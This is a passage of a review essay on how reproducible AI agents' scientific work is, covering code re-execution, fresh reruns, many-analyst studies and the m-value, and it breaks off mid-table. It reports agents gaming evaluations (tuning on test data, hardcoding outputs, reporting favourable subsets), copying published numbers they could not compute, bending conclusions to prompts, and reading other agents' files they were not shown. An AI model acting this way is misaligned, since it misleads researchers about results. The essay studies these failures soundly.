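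Leaked answers are harder to spot from the outputs, because the code runs properly and the scores look good. Several examples come from *A Society of AI Scientists*, a November 2026 preprint by Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and colleagues, summarised in Maier's *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (2026). For twelve weeks, 936 agents run by 35 human laboratories shared a preprint server and a chat workspace, and wrote 936 studies with code and data. Most were experiments on small language models, so other agents could check them by running code.

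In the last week, one laboratory's agents founded a journal. When its referees ran out of credit and stopped working, the editor, also an agent, read the code of three waiting submissions and found a serious fault in each within 15 minutes. One program that was supposed to verify answers looked them up in the answer key. One prompt gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover. One script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. Running the code again would repeat all three faults because they are part of the code.

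Maier describes another case in which an agent rechecked its own work soon after the editor had warned about these faults. The agent found that benchmark answers had leaked into its experiment, and it withdrew the paper. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, which was no longer statistically significant.

### Referees with and without the code

The agents in this experiment also kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the output files behind them. In audits, agents recomputed headline findings from the saved output files and reproduced every claim they tested. This suggests that a ledger can prevent much of the misattribution in *Into the Unknown*. But recomputing a result from output files cannot show whether the agent interpreted those files correctly. According to Maier, agents once plotted thousands of rate-limit errors, which a server returns when it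 has received too many requests, as a "collapse" of self-improvement. Anyone who recomputed that plot from the saved files would see the same apparent collapse.

The journal's ordinary referees read only the text of each paper. In a test with 16 flawed drafts, they caught the flaw in 11. They then read corrected versions of the same drafts, which disclosed the limitation, and raised the same objection to 10 of them. They objected almost as often after the correction (63%) as before it (69%). The agent editor said these referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one", so an editor could have learned very little from their objections.

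A guest editor ran a more informative test by turning 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts. For instance, if a referee suspects that a result depends on a few unusual cases, a script can remove those cases and rerun the analysis. On the deposited data, the scripts for major criticisms overturned the paper's headline conclusion in 77 of 156 cases, and those for minor criticisms did so in 24 of 120. Nobody could have reliably identified the decisive major criticisms just by reading them.

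These scripts deliberately change one part of the analysis, which plain re-execution does not do. They also depend on re-execution, since all the other steps in the code must still work.

### How well agents re-execute human research

Code that human scientists publish often fails to run on another computer. A package may be missing, or a script may look for a file in a folder that exists only on the author's laptop. Agents can now repair many of these problems. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) tested two agents on SocSci-Repro-Bench, a set of 221 tasks from 54 papers. To separate the agents' mistakes from faults in the materials, the researchers ran the published code three times and kept only results that came out the same each time. They added ten tasks that nobody could reproduce because data or code was missing.

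Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, got 93.4% of the tasks right, and every task right in 78% of the papers. Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex, got 62.1% of the tasks right, and every task right in 35.8% of the papers. Codex often could not get the code to run and gave no answer on 17.8% of tasks, while Claude Code answered every task. In 2024, the best agent on the hardest level of CORE-Bench, a similar benchmark, scored 19%.

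An agent that edits a script to make it run is no longer running exactly the saved code. Changing a file path is harmless, but replacing an outdated statistical function may change the results. A careful re-execution therefore includes a list of the agent's edits.

The most worrying finding came from the ten impossible tasks, where the right answer is that the result cannot be reproduced. Both agents gave that answer every time when they had only the code and data. When the researchers also supplied the published paper, Claude Code's score fell to 63.3% and Codex's to 90%. The agents tended to take the expected numbers from the paper instead of reporting that they could not compute them.

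The researchers then used a confirmatory prompt to tell the agents to explore "alternative analytically defensible approaches" and choose the results closest to those in the published paper. Codex's score on the impossible tasks fell from 90% to 60%. Claude Code scored 70%, which the researchers present as a drop from 100%. But Claude Code had already dropped to 63.3% when it received the published paper without the prompt, so adding the prompt did not lower its score further. The evidence that such prompts mislead agents therefore comes only from Codex, on ten tasks with three runs each, while the evidence that seeing the published answer misleads them comes from both agents.

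With the same prompt, Codex scored 74.1% over all tasks, up from 65.4% with the paper alone, because it gave up far less often. Pressure to match the paper apparently makes an agent more persistent, which helps if the result can be reproduced but does harm otherwise. It is safer to keep the published results from the agent that runs the code and have a separate program compare its numbers with them afterwards.

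Results on CORE-Bench support the same conclusion. Claude Code and Codex both scored 100% on its social-science tasks when the materials showed the papers' titles and authors. Without this information, Claude Code scored 88.9% and Codex scored 76.5%. The agents may have recognised the papers and retrieved or inferred some of the answers.

*An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research* (Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro, 2026) applied a similar idea to 4,452 articles from five leading economics journals. The workflow runs the published code, looks for discrepancies with the article, and tests how sensitive the results are. It flagged discrepancies in the main text or appendices of 3,460 articles (78%).

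An article may contain hundreds of numbers, and one discrepancy in an appendix is enough to include it in the 78%, so that figure is not the share of findings that are wrong. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science* reports that when human researchers tried to reproduce 110 articles in those fields, more than 85% of the published claims could be reproduced computationally. *Scaling Reproducibility* (2026) describes an AI workflow that succeeded on 87% of 92 studies, all of which used the same method for estimating causes and effects. Incomplete materials caused the failures.

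The sensitivity tests in the economics workflow reveal more about the findings themselves. In 963 of 1,908 articles, removing a single unit from the data changed at least one reported estimate by more than 100%. Some of these estimates may have been close to zero, where even a small change is a large percentage. Even so, a result can be identical every time the code is run and still depend on a single unit.

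All these studies gave the agent the original code or let it use the code as a guide. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* tests reimplementation from a paper's text alone, so it belongs with independent re-derivation.

### "The number came out again, so the finding is verified"

Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2026) gave ScientistTwo, a research agent from Google, 107 research problems and report that it beat the best human result on 86. Their audit reruns the released code to confirm each reported number, looks for violations of the task's rules, confirms that the cited works exist, and compares the written method with the code. On this basis they call the results "fully verified and reproducible". The audit is much more thorough than rerunning the code alone, but whether it justifies the word "verified" depends on several assumptions that connect each number to the scientific finding.

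The argument assumes that the code computed the number again. An auditor can easily confirm this by clearing the old outputs and looking for results typed directly into the code. The judge found such results in only 2 of the 135 submissions to *Into the Unknown*, so the assumption usually holds.

This check also assumes that the number measures what the paper's sentence describes. The 47 misattributed numbers show how often that assumption is wrong and how little it helps to search for the same digits. An auditor can settle this for a paper's main score by rerunning the named experiment and comparing the two scores, but the less prominent numbers in the text need the same check.

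The code also has to do what the paper describes. Rerunning it cannot test this, so an auditor has to compare the two. In the audit that *ScientistOne* describes, language models make this comparison several times and the majority decides. Human reviewers corrected the flagged problems in the other three parts of that audit, which could remove false alarms but was not designed to find problems the models had missed.

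The claim also depends on sound data and a sound evaluation, and re-execution does not check either. If the labels are wrong or the answers have leaked into the inputs, each rerun produces the same wrong number. An audit for rule violations may catch a leak, as the agent editor did.

Finally, the number has to support the conclusion, and agents seem especially weak here. Maier reports that in *A Society of AI Scientists*, 552 abstracts reported results that were not statistically significant, and 68% of them treated this as proof that there was no effect. A small study can easily miss a real effect, so the inference is invalid even if every number is correct. In Fujimura's wetland paper, the numbers matched byte for byte, but the control tests did not support the claim in the abstract.

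Running the saved code again can verify that the computation gives the reported number. Whether the finding is true also depends on other premises, which need separate evidence.

Defenders of re-execution can accept all of this and still argue that it takes little time and removes a common class of false claims. The evidence largely supports them. In *Into the Unknown*, the agents needed 1,943 hours to produce the 135 submissions, and the judge needed 63 hours to evaluate them. That evaluation involved more than rerunning code, but it gives an idea of how much less time it takes to check a paper than to write one. False claims of this kind are also common, since reported numbers contradicted the evidence in 85 of the submissions.

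A made-up example shows how much re-execution can help. Suppose that 60 of 100 agent-written papers reach a true conclusion and 40 a false one. Of the false ones, 25 depend on a number that the saved code doesn't produce, and 15 on bad data or bad reasoning. If all the true papers pass re-execution and those 25 fail, 75 papers remain, and the share with true conclusions rises from 60% to 80%. A second re-execution leaves it at 80%, because the 15 papers with bad data or reasoning pass every time.

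A reader therefore learns more from a failed rerun than from a successful one. If the same data and software do not reproduce the number, the paper's claim cannot stand as written. If they do, other researchers at least have working code they can use to test their objections, as the guest editor did with the 276 criticisms.

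## Starting the agent again: stable conclusions and missed discoveries

Re-executing an agent's code repeats every choice the agent made, while in a fresh rerun the agent makes those choices anew. The share of reruns that end in a given conclusion estimates the probability that this agent reports that conclusion when given the same task and inputs.

This probability depends on the agent as well as on the claim, so it can change if someone rewords the instructions or switches to another model. Measuring it well also takes many runs. An agent that reports a conclusion 55% of the time has about a 1 in 20 chance of reporting it in five runs in a row.

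Runs that produce no usable result should be counted too. In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) had four agents try to improve published machine-learning models in fields such as astronomy and chemistry. On 7 of the 20 benchmarks, Gemini 3.1 Pro finished its first run without saving a model that the researchers could evaluate. They started it again until it saved one, which took five runs in one case. They acknowledge that this probably inflates Gemini's score.

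Anyone who reports that runs agree also has to say what the runs agree on. Two runs may share a plan (which hypotheses to test), a method (how to test them), a number or a conclusion, and they can share any one of these without the others.

### Thirty plans and 35 analyses

Kleidermacher, Windt and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Models for Experimental Quantum Systems with Agentic AI*, measured agreement on plans and on numbers separately. They study colour centres, which are light-emitting defects in crystals that may be useful for quantum computers and networks. Their agent receives measurements and a document describing the experiment, and must work out which physical model explains the data, for example how many defects are emitting light. It writes a research plan and then a library of code before carrying out the analysis.

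The researchers had the agent write 30 plans from the same document. They did this for two experiments, one on diamond and one on silicon carbide, and with two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Fable 5. To compare two plans, they listed the items in each and calculated an F1 score:

F1 = 2 × (items in both plans) / (items in the first plan + items in the second)

If two plans each list five physical models and share three, the score is 0.6. Identical lists score 1. For physical models, pairs of plans scored 0.61 to 0.64 on average for diamond and 0.84 to 0.86 for silicon carbide. The averages ranged from 0.58 to 0.68 for analysis methods and from 0.30 to 0.41 for the papers the agent had read.

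Some of this agreement came from the researchers. Their document on the silicon carbide experiment named three physical effects to consider, and all three appeared consistently in the plans. The higher score for silicon carbide may therefore partly reflect how much the researchers had already decided.

Next, they fixed one plan per experiment and had the agent carry out the analysis 35 times. The numbers now agreed closely. With Sonnet, the middle half of the values for every parameter spanned less than 1.8% of the median in the diamond experiment and less than 0.06% in the silicon carbide experiment. A few silicon carbide runs gave values far from the rest. The paper suggests that the code library, written before the analysis, may have helped keep the runs consistent.

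Kleidermacher and her co-authors conclude that most of the variation arises in planning. That fits their results, but they did not carry the 30 different plans through to final numbers, so the experiment doesn't show how much the conclusions of complete reruns would differ.

The close agreement is also weak evidence that the numbers are accurate. In the agent's original analysis of the diamond data, the dimmer of two defects had a coupling strength of 0.39 GHz, with a statistical uncertainty of 0.04 GHz, or about 10%. The 35 reruns agreed much more closely than that because they all fitted the same photon counts. Using the spread between reruns as an error bar would make the result look several times more precise than it is.

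### Different analyses of the same participants

*Closing the empirical loop* (Wehr, Rideaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of more than 50 agents that ran psychological studies with 288 people recruited online. One study tested whether people with more precise visual working memory are better at spatial reasoning in general. The system found negligible relationships.

The researchers then ran this study five more times on the same question and data, leaving the method free to vary. The analyses differed considerably in design and emphasis, but all five runs reached the same broad conclusions. In the quantum study, by contrast, the researchers held the plan fixed and looked at the numbers.

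The agreement among the runs is encouraging but fairly weak evidence of stability. Wehr and colleagues describe the agreement without measuring it, and a finding of "no meaningful relationship" is easy to agree on, since many different analyses can fail to detect an effect. The system calculated that this study needed 566 participants, about twice as many as the 277 who provided usable data. The five reruns used the same 277 people, so they could not make up for the missing participants.

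The researchers also removed the agents that review other agents' work, doing three reruns for each of four stages. Without reviewers for the methods, the analysis or the writing, one of the three reruns failed completely. As with the programming agents, consistency depended on the harness as well as the models.

### Similar scores by different routes

*AUTOSCIENTISTS* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) presents a team of nine agents that propose changes to a program, test them and keep the ones that help. In one task, the program trains a small language model, and the agents try to lower the model's error in predicting text, measured in bits per byte. Three independent runs started at 0.998 and ended at 0.9777, 0.9795 and 0.9780, after 62 to 75 experiments each.

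The three runs reached similar final scores through different changes. One changed the number of iterations in the optimiser, another changed how the learning rate falls, and the third halved the batch size. All three support the claim that such a team can bring the error down to about 0.978, but the first two runs' scores don't show whether halving the batch size helps.

Runs with similar scores can also lead to different conclusions. On another task, predicting which molecules block hERG, an ion channel in the heart, three runs scored 0.867, 0.830 and 0.862 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The first score beat about 86% of the entries on a public leaderboard. The second beat at most 43%, since a larger team's score of 0.843 on the same task beat only 43%. Whether the team appeared to outperform most competitors would therefore have depended on whether someone saw only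 the first run or only the second.

### Reruns when the right answer is known

Simulations let researchers check which runs are right. In *UNSATZ*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) created 80 artificial worlds, such as two populations that compete for hidden resources. The agent has to infer each world's equations, which the researchers already know. It chooses experiments within a limited budget and proposes equations, and the researchers test its final proposal on experiments it has never seen. In most worlds, success means a prediction error below a tenth of the system's own variation.

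Four agents each attempted their worlds three times. Each repeat had new measurement noise, and the agent could buy different experiments, so the runs differ in their data as well as in the agent's choices.

| Agent | Worlds attempted | Never solved | Solved once | Solved twice | Solved all three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 20 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 20 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 7 |
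| DeepSeek v4.1 Flash | 80 | 55 | 9 | 5 | 11 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 80 | 58 | 6 | 6 | 10 |

The two cheaper agents each solved about the same number of worlds on every attempt. DeepSeek, for example, solved 18, 18 and 16. But the agents did not always solve the same worlds each time. Across the four agents, there were 77 cases in which an agent solved a world at least once, and the agent succeeded all three times in only 36 of them. In the other 41, at least one attempt produced equations that predict the system correctly and at least one did not. The failed attempts don't make those equations any less accurate.

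When GPT-6 Astra or Claude solved a world on the first attempt, another attempt succeeded 85% of the time. When they failed on the first attempt, another succeeded 30% of the time. For DeepSeek and Gemini, the rates were 70% and 6%. Retrying after a failure is therefore much more worthwhile with the stronger agents.

The simulations also show how hard it is to tell whether two runs have found the same thing. Of the 230 successful proposals in the main experiment, 224 contained different terms from the true equations. In one ecology world, GPT-6 Astra's equations passed every test although they were wrong about which population uses up which resource. If another run found the right mechanism, its predictions would match this run's even though its description of the biology would differ.

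*FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) used published findings as the known answers. Agents received the research question from each of 30 papers on the behaviour of language models, but not the experimental design or conclusions. Each agent attempted each task three times. The researchers broke the agent's conclusions into single claims and compared them with the paper's, using an F1 score from 0 to 100. The best agent, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, averaged 46.7.

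Most of these runs date from August 2025, so the average is a poor guide to current agents, but the differences between runs are still informative. On one task, Claude Code's three runs had a mean of 66.7 and a standard deviation of 47.1, which is what two perfect scores and a zero would give. A single run would have shown either a complete success or a complete failure.

On another task, all four agents made the same mistake in every run. The original study tested whether a patient's race affects a model's medical predictions. Its researchers removed every sign of race from the clinical notes and then put back a single label, so that any change in the prediction had to come from the label. The agents skipped the first step and added labels to notes that still contained other clues to the patient's race. Two of the agents scored zero in all three runs.

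### Rediscovering an idea and confirming it

Zhong and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.6 four times on each of six benchmarks. One of them, PFDelta, tests a model that predicts how power flows through an electricity grid. The power entering each point should match the power leaving it, and the benchmark measures how far the model's predictions violate this balance. In the first run, the agent added a squared form of this measure to the model's training objective to train it directly to reduce these violations, and the error fell by 64.4%. Of the three later runs, one found the same idea and reduced the error by 65.3%, while the two that missed it reduced the error by 32.5% and 29.4%.

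The results were more stable on the other benchmarks. Four runs improved a model for analysing images of Mars by 44% to 48%, mainly by switching to a stronger standard network, and four runs on dark-matter signals gained 7% to 8%. The paper concludes that routine engineering improvements are easier to repeat than insights. This is plausible, but the evidence includes only one benchmark where the result depended on an insight.

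A run tests an idea only if the agent thinks of it, so finding the idea in two runs out of four doesn't mean there is a 50% chance that it's right. Better evidence comes from how the researchers scored each run. A separate agent evaluated the finished model on test data that the research agent had never seen. This confirms that the improvement is real without anyone having to rediscover it.

The evaluation confirms only the combined effect of the changes, because the first run also adjusted the learning-rate schedule and the weight of another part of the objective. To test the idea on its own, a researcher could describe it to a fresh agent and have that agent train the model with and without the new term, using several random seeds. The researcher should share the hypothesis but not the reported improvement, since coding agents that have seen a published result tend to copy it when they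 can't compute it.

Rediscovery also depends heavily on which agent is used. In a task on predicting the effects of protein mutations, the team of agents built by Gao and colleagues started from an existing model and improved it in three independent runs. In every run, the team found the same two kinds of change, which were using more predictors and transforming the target values to change the shape of their distribution. A single agent with the same starting model and number of experiments found the first change but not the second in any of its three runs. Someone using those runs to check the team's discovery would therefore have failed to reproduce the transformation.

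Suppose an agent finds a certain true result in one run out of ten. The probability that ten independent reruns all miss it is 0.9^10, or about 35%. The agent would need 29 reruns to have a 95% chance of finding it at least once.

Suppose that half of 200 claims of this kind are true, and that the agent never reports the false ones again, which makes a miss the strongest possible evidence against a claim. Ten reruns would then miss all 100 false claims and about 35 of the true ones, so a claim that didn't reappear would still have a 26% chance of being true.

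Now suppose the agent finds true results of this kind in nine runs out of ten. A single rerun misses the 100 false claims and only about 10 of the true ones, so about 9% of the claims that don't reappear are true. One miss by this agent is therefore stronger evidence against a claim than ten misses by an agent that rarely finds such results.

Nobody knows this probability for a new discovery. A claim that appears once in ten runs may be a correct result that the agent rarely reaches or a mistake it occasionally makes, and the frequency alone doesn't show which. Tests with known answers give a rough idea of how often an agent solves problems of similar difficulty. For an important claim, though, it is usually better to use the computing time to test the claim directly than to rerun the agent until it produces the claim again. A laboratory that can test claims directly needs only one run to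 succeed, so a high pass@k is enough.

Failing to reproduce a finding is stronger evidence against it when the task requires the agent to test it. In each rerun of the working-memory study, the agent had to report whether memory precision predicts spatial ability, so a strong relationship would have contradicted the original finding. On PFDelta, the agent only had to lower the error, so it could finish without considering the power-balance idea. Researchers who report reruns should therefore count runs that contradict a claim separately from runs that never address it.

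### Whether the path to a discovery must be reproducible

In their 2025 survey of agentic science, Wei and colleagues argued that reproducing an agent's discovery means repeating the whole trajectory that led to it. If a company announces a discovery and nobody else can get the agent to make it, outsiders may reasonably wonder whether the agent did the work, or whether the company picked one lucky result from hundreds of runs.

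One possible reply draws on the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who in *Experience and Prediction* (1938) separated the *context of discovery*, how a person arrives at an idea, from the *context of justification*, the reasons for accepting it. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. Other chemists could check whether the structure explained how benzene and its compounds behave without having to repeat the dream. By the same reasoning, the two PFDelta runs that missed the power-balance idea have no bearing on whether the idea works.

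Much of this disagreement goes away once the claim is specific. The claim that an agent can make discoveries like this one is about the agent, so testing it requires reruns, while the claim that adding this term improves predictions of power flow is about a model and has to be tested on new data. A company that announces "our agent discovered X" is making both claims and needs both kinds of evidence. Because runs vary so much, Zhong and colleagues use their benchmarks to see what the best run can contribute to a scientific problem rather than to rank the agents.

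Even under Reichenbach's distinction, how an agent reached a result can matter, because its search often produces the evidence that is supposed to justify the result. In a pilot study, Zhong and her co-authors gave an agent 12 tasks with the original code and all the data. On five of them, the agent made its score meaningless in ways such as reporting results only for a favourable part of the test set, using test data to choose its settings, or writing the final outputs directly into the code. A reader can't interpret such a score without knowing how the agent got it. In the main experiment, where the research agent had no access to the test data, auditing agents found no such behaviour in any run.

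A search can also produce false improvements without any cheating. In the language-model task, the same program gets slightly different scores with different random seeds. Agents that keep every change that appears to help will keep some that were only lucky, and will then compare later changes with an inflated score. Gao and colleagues call this "champion pollution". Their system accepts a change at once only if the improvement is more than twice the standard deviation of the noise. It retests smaller improvements with a second seed and accepts them only if both tests beat the current best.

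This rule still accepts many useless changes. Suppose a change has no effect, the noise is normally distributed, and the current best score is accurate. Accepting every apparent improvement would mean accepting this change half the time. The two-step rule would accept it about 26% of the time, because 2.3% of useless changes exceed the threshold and half of the 47.7% that show a smaller apparent improvement pass the second test.

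Still, noise probably doesn't explain the team's overall progress. In a longer search of 93 experiments, the error fell from 0.9777 to 0.9730. That is nearly seven times the standard deviation of the noise, which the researchers estimated at 0.0007. If all 93 programs were equally good, the best score would typically be only about 2.5 standard deviations better than average. But the agents used the same validation text throughout, so some of the improvement may be specific to that text. Rerunning the whole search would not settle this, because it would use the same text.

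For the protein task, the researchers had a better test. The agents developed their method on one dataset, which measures how mutations in a coronavirus protein affect its binding to human cells. The researchers then froze the method from the best run and applied it to all 217 datasets in the benchmark. The average correlation between the predicted and measured rankings of mutations rose from 0.657 to 0.700, although the squared error also rose slightly. As long as the other 216 datasets played no part in the search, this result supports the method, however many failed approaches the agents tried first and whether or not they would find it again.

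## When runs disagree because they analyse the data differently

Researchers can check whether an agent improved a power-grid model by scoring the model on new data. There is no such score for a question like whether immigration reduces public support for the welfare state. An agent that tries to answer this question from survey data must choose which countries and years to include, how to measure immigration and support, what to adjust for, and which statistical model and test to use. An *analysis path* is one complete set of these choices, from the data to a conclusion.

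An analysis with five choices and three reasonable options for each has 3^5, or 243, possible paths, and two runs of the same agent can easily take different ones. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) had six language models write data-analysis code in a single attempt and found that the results differed even between attempts with identical settings.

### Human teams with the same data

Scientists had this problem before they had agents. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (Silberzahn et al., 2018), 29 teams used the same data to test whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not. In *Nonstandard Errors* (Menkveld et al., 2024), 164 finance teams tested six hypotheses on the same market data. The variation between teams' estimates was about as large as the statistical uncertainty within a single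 team's analysis. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) puts the workload of that project at about 27 person-years.

In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (Breznau, Rinke and colleagues, 2022), seventy-three teams tested whether immigration reduces support for social policies. Their estimates ranged from large negative to large positive effects. The analysis choices that the organisers recorded explained very little of this variation.

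Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, objected that the teams had tested several hypotheses instead of one, because they could choose among different measures of immigration and six measures of policy support. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, answered that they wanted to recreate a common situation in social science, where researchers have a hypothesis and some data that seem suitable for testing it. They were not looking for the best test. The original study shows that a hypothesis stated in words only loosely determines the analysis, but it probably overstates how much researchers disagree once they have settled on what to measure.

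### Agents that all estimate the same quantity

*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) removed much of this ambiguity by telling each agent exactly which quantity to estimate. The study used the referee data, a randomised trial of AI assistance for programmers, and US election surveys used to test whether television news ties people's policy positions more closely to their ideology. The agents still chose how to clean the data, what to adjust for and which model to fit.

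The researchers ran each of four language models with five sets of instructions, producing 4,946 runs. One set was neutral, one described the hypothesis as plausible and one described it as implausible. Another asked for analyses that support the hypothesis within conventional practice, and the last openly encouraged *p-hacking* (trying analyses until one gives a statistically significant result). An auditing agent then read the full trace of each run and rejected those with serious faults, such as invented results or an estimate of the wrong quantity. It passed 3,303 runs, or 67%.

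The runs that passed the audit still disagreed, even about the direction of the effect on the television question. The share of runs supporting the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher, depending on the dataset, among agents encouraged to p-hack than among agents told that the hypothesis was implausible. Calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible, without encouraging p-hacking, made only a modest difference. The auditor rejected 57% of the runs with p-hacking instructions and 23% of those with neutral ones, which narrowed the gap in support between the two groups but did not close it.

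The auditor ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the four models under test. It rejected 18% of Sonnet's runs and 26% to 48% of the other models' runs. Sonnet may have been the best analyst of the four, but the auditor may also have been lenient towards work like its own.

In a smaller test, Bertran and his co-authors gave agents one human team's written method from the referee study and let them fill in whatever it left open. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's original estimate. This is a good use of fresh reruns because it shows whether a published description of a method is complete enough to determine the result. If the estimates had scattered, the traces would have shown which undocumented choices were responsible.

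### One choice behind most of a disagreement

Gao and Xiao repeated the design of the finance study with 150 agents, 100 running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 50 running Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent received ten years of trading records for a fund that tracks the S&P 500 share index and estimated how six features of the market had changed per year. For each feature, they then looked for the single analytical choice that explained the largest share of the variance between agents.

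| Feature of the market | Width of the middle half of the estimates (percentage points per year) | Most influential choice | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading volume | 10.69 | Count dollars or shares | 95% |
| Quoted spread | 0.43 | Use logarithms or plain values | 88% |
| Price impact | 10.34 | Type of measure | 62% |
| Volatility | 0.54 | Use logarithms or plain values | 21% |
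| Market efficiency | 2.43 | Ignore or keep the sign of a correlation | 17% |
| Realised spread | 5.28 | How to weight trades | 14% |

The agents that measured trading volume in dollars typically found that it rose by 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found that it fell by 4.6%. All 150 estimates were statistically significant. Neither group made a mistake, because fewer shares changed hands but at higher prices. The claim "trading volume rose" is incomplete, and reruns can't settle it until someone specifies whether volume means dollars or shares. In a case like this, the useful response is to find the choice that causes the disagreement and decide which option fits the question.

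Counting votes would have been misleading, because the agents' choice of measure varied with the model they ran on. Of the 150 Claude agents, 60 counted shares. When Gao and Xiao gave the same task to agents running on OpenAI's Codex, 34 of 35 counted shares. Someone who reran only the Codex agents would have seen almost complete agreement that volume fell, even though the Claude agents were divided. The two Claude models also chose different measures of market efficiency. 87% of the Sonnet agents used measures based on autocorrelation (how far one price change predicts the next), while every Opus agent used a variance ratio, which compares price swings over short and long periods.

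All 150 agents fitted a straight-line trend. In the human study, 58% of the teams had instead calculated relative changes, an approach no agent tried. Gao and Xiao note that their instructions may have encouraged trend lines. Even so, agents may agree on a method because none of them considered the alternative.

### Convergence by copying

After analysing the data independently, each agent received written reviews from two other agents and revised its work. Of the 150 agents, 42% changed a measure, but the spread of the estimates stayed almost the same. Across the six features, 28% of the estimates moved towards the median and 36% moved away from it.

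The agents then read the five highest-rated reports. Among agents that ended up with the same type of measure, the spread fell by 80% to 99%, but the way they reached agreement gives little reason to trust it. On market efficiency, 71% of the agents using autocorrelation switched to the variance ratio that the top reports used. On volume, 87% of the agents that had measured it in dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars. Gao and Xiao found no analytical reason for these switches and describe the result as agreement on whom to copy.

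In trial runs without isolation, agents found other agents' files, which they had not been shown, and copied from them. Starting an agent with an empty memory therefore does not guarantee an independent rerun.

### Estimates that stay put while conclusions move

In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) gave the immigration question 20 times each to Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, and Codex, running GPT-5.5. Claude Code fitted about 53 models per run and Codex about 18, compared with 16 for a random sample of 20 human teams. None of the agents' models matched a human team's model on all 174 choices the researchers compared. Still, the agents' estimates were mostly similar to the human ones, and most were statistically indistinguishable from zero.

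The researchers then repeated the runs with an instruction to select the results that most closely matched the hypothesis. Claude Code's estimates changed little. The share that were significantly negative rose from 18.7% to 26.0%, a difference within the statistical uncertainty. But in 18 of 20 runs it concluded that the hypothesis was supported, up from two without the instruction. Codex reached that conclusion in five runs, up from three. Comparing only the estimates would have missed how strongly the instruction affected Claude Code's conclusions.

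Alizadeh and colleagues attribute Claude Code's reversal mainly to missing decision rules. Under the slanted instruction, 12 of its 20 plans had no rule for turning the estimates into a verdict, compared with nine under the neutral one. This seems to be only part of the explanation, because the verdicts also changed among runs that had a rule. None of the 11 such runs under the neutral instruction supported the hypothesis, compared with at least six of the eight under the slanted one. An agent can evidently write a rule that gives the answer it was asked for, so the rule has to come from someone else or be fixed before the agent receives such an instruction.

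### Opposite beliefs, opposite findings

In another condition of the same study, the agents were simply told that they believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policies, and their average estimates barely changed. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) found the opposite. The researchers gave each agent a *persona*, a paragraph stating a belief for or against immigration, and told it to analyse the data rigorously. They ran 20 agents with each persona. Each agent ran ten rounds of ten analyses, with access to its earlier results, and then chose one of the 100 as its finding.

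The pro-immigration agents tended to report positive effects of immigration on welfare support, and the anti-immigration agents negative ones. The average gap between their estimates was 0.020, or two percentage points of support for each additional percentage point of immigrants in the population, compared with 0.028 between researchers with opposing views in Breznau's study of human teams. Agents with opposing personas also diverged on three other questions, about coffee and health, social media and teenagers' mental health, and gut bacteria and body weight.

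Next, Miao and his co-authors shuffled the immigration figures among the countries and survey years, so that any remaining link between immigration and attitudes was due to chance. The personas still reported different effects, with a gap of 0.008. The agents' choices created this disagreement, since the shuffled data contained no real effect.

In the traces, the two personas got nearly the same results in the first round. The gap between them grew as the agents decided what to try next, and again when they picked their final result. In one pair of runs, both agents saw small negative estimates from a simple regression. The anti-immigration agent took them as evidence, while the pro-immigration agent attributed them to differences between countries and added controls. Pro-immigration agents also relied more on migration flows, which usually gave positive estimates, and less on the share of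 residents born abroad, which usually gave negative ones.

Reviewers could not easily spot the slant in the finished analyses. A reviewing agent running another company's model passed 137 of the 160 analyses, and a majority of human experts passed 31 of the 40 they saw. But the experts often disagreed, so a pass means that some statisticians find the analysis defensible, not that it is sound.

The search may explain why Miao's study found an effect of belief where Alizadeh and colleagues did not. Miao's agents had to choose one result out of 100, and their instructions told them to recall their perspective before every round. Alizadeh and colleagues instead averaged the results of all the statistical models that an agent ran. Miao's first round showed almost no gap, which fits this explanation. But the studies also used different AI models, and only an experiment that tests both designs on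 the same agents could settle the question.

### The m-value

Because the agents logged all 100 analyses, Miao and colleagues could ask how unusual a reported result is among the results that someone could have reported from the same data. They call their measure the *m-value*, short for multiverse value. Let *D* be the data, *A* an analysis path drawn at random from a specified distribution of acceptable paths, and *T*(*D*, *A*) the estimate that this path produces. For a reported estimate *t*_0,

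*m*(*t*_0) = 2 × min{ Pr[*T*(*D*, *A*) ≤ *t*_0], Pr[*T*(*D*, *A*) ≥ *t*_0] }

The m-value is twice the share of paths with an estimate at least as low as the reported one, or twice the share with an estimate at least as high, whichever is smaller. It compares different analyses of the same data, whereas a p-value describes what would happen if the same analysis were applied to new data and there were no effect.

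The distribution of paths comes from a procedure the researchers call *Agentic Bootstrap*. A language model writes three personas, one for each of the two opposing sides of a question and one that is neutral. For immigration, 20 agents per persona ran 100 analyses each, or about 6,000 in total. The reviewing agent removed those with major errors, leaving 4,392. The m-value of any published estimate on this question is twice the share of those remaining analyses that fall in the tail beyond that estimate. The whole set cost about $100.

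Suppose that 20 ways of analysing the data each produce an estimate of an effect, in percentage points. Fifteen measure immigration as a stock, the share of residents born abroad, and five measure it as a flow, the number of people arriving each year.

| Measure | Estimates |
|---|---|
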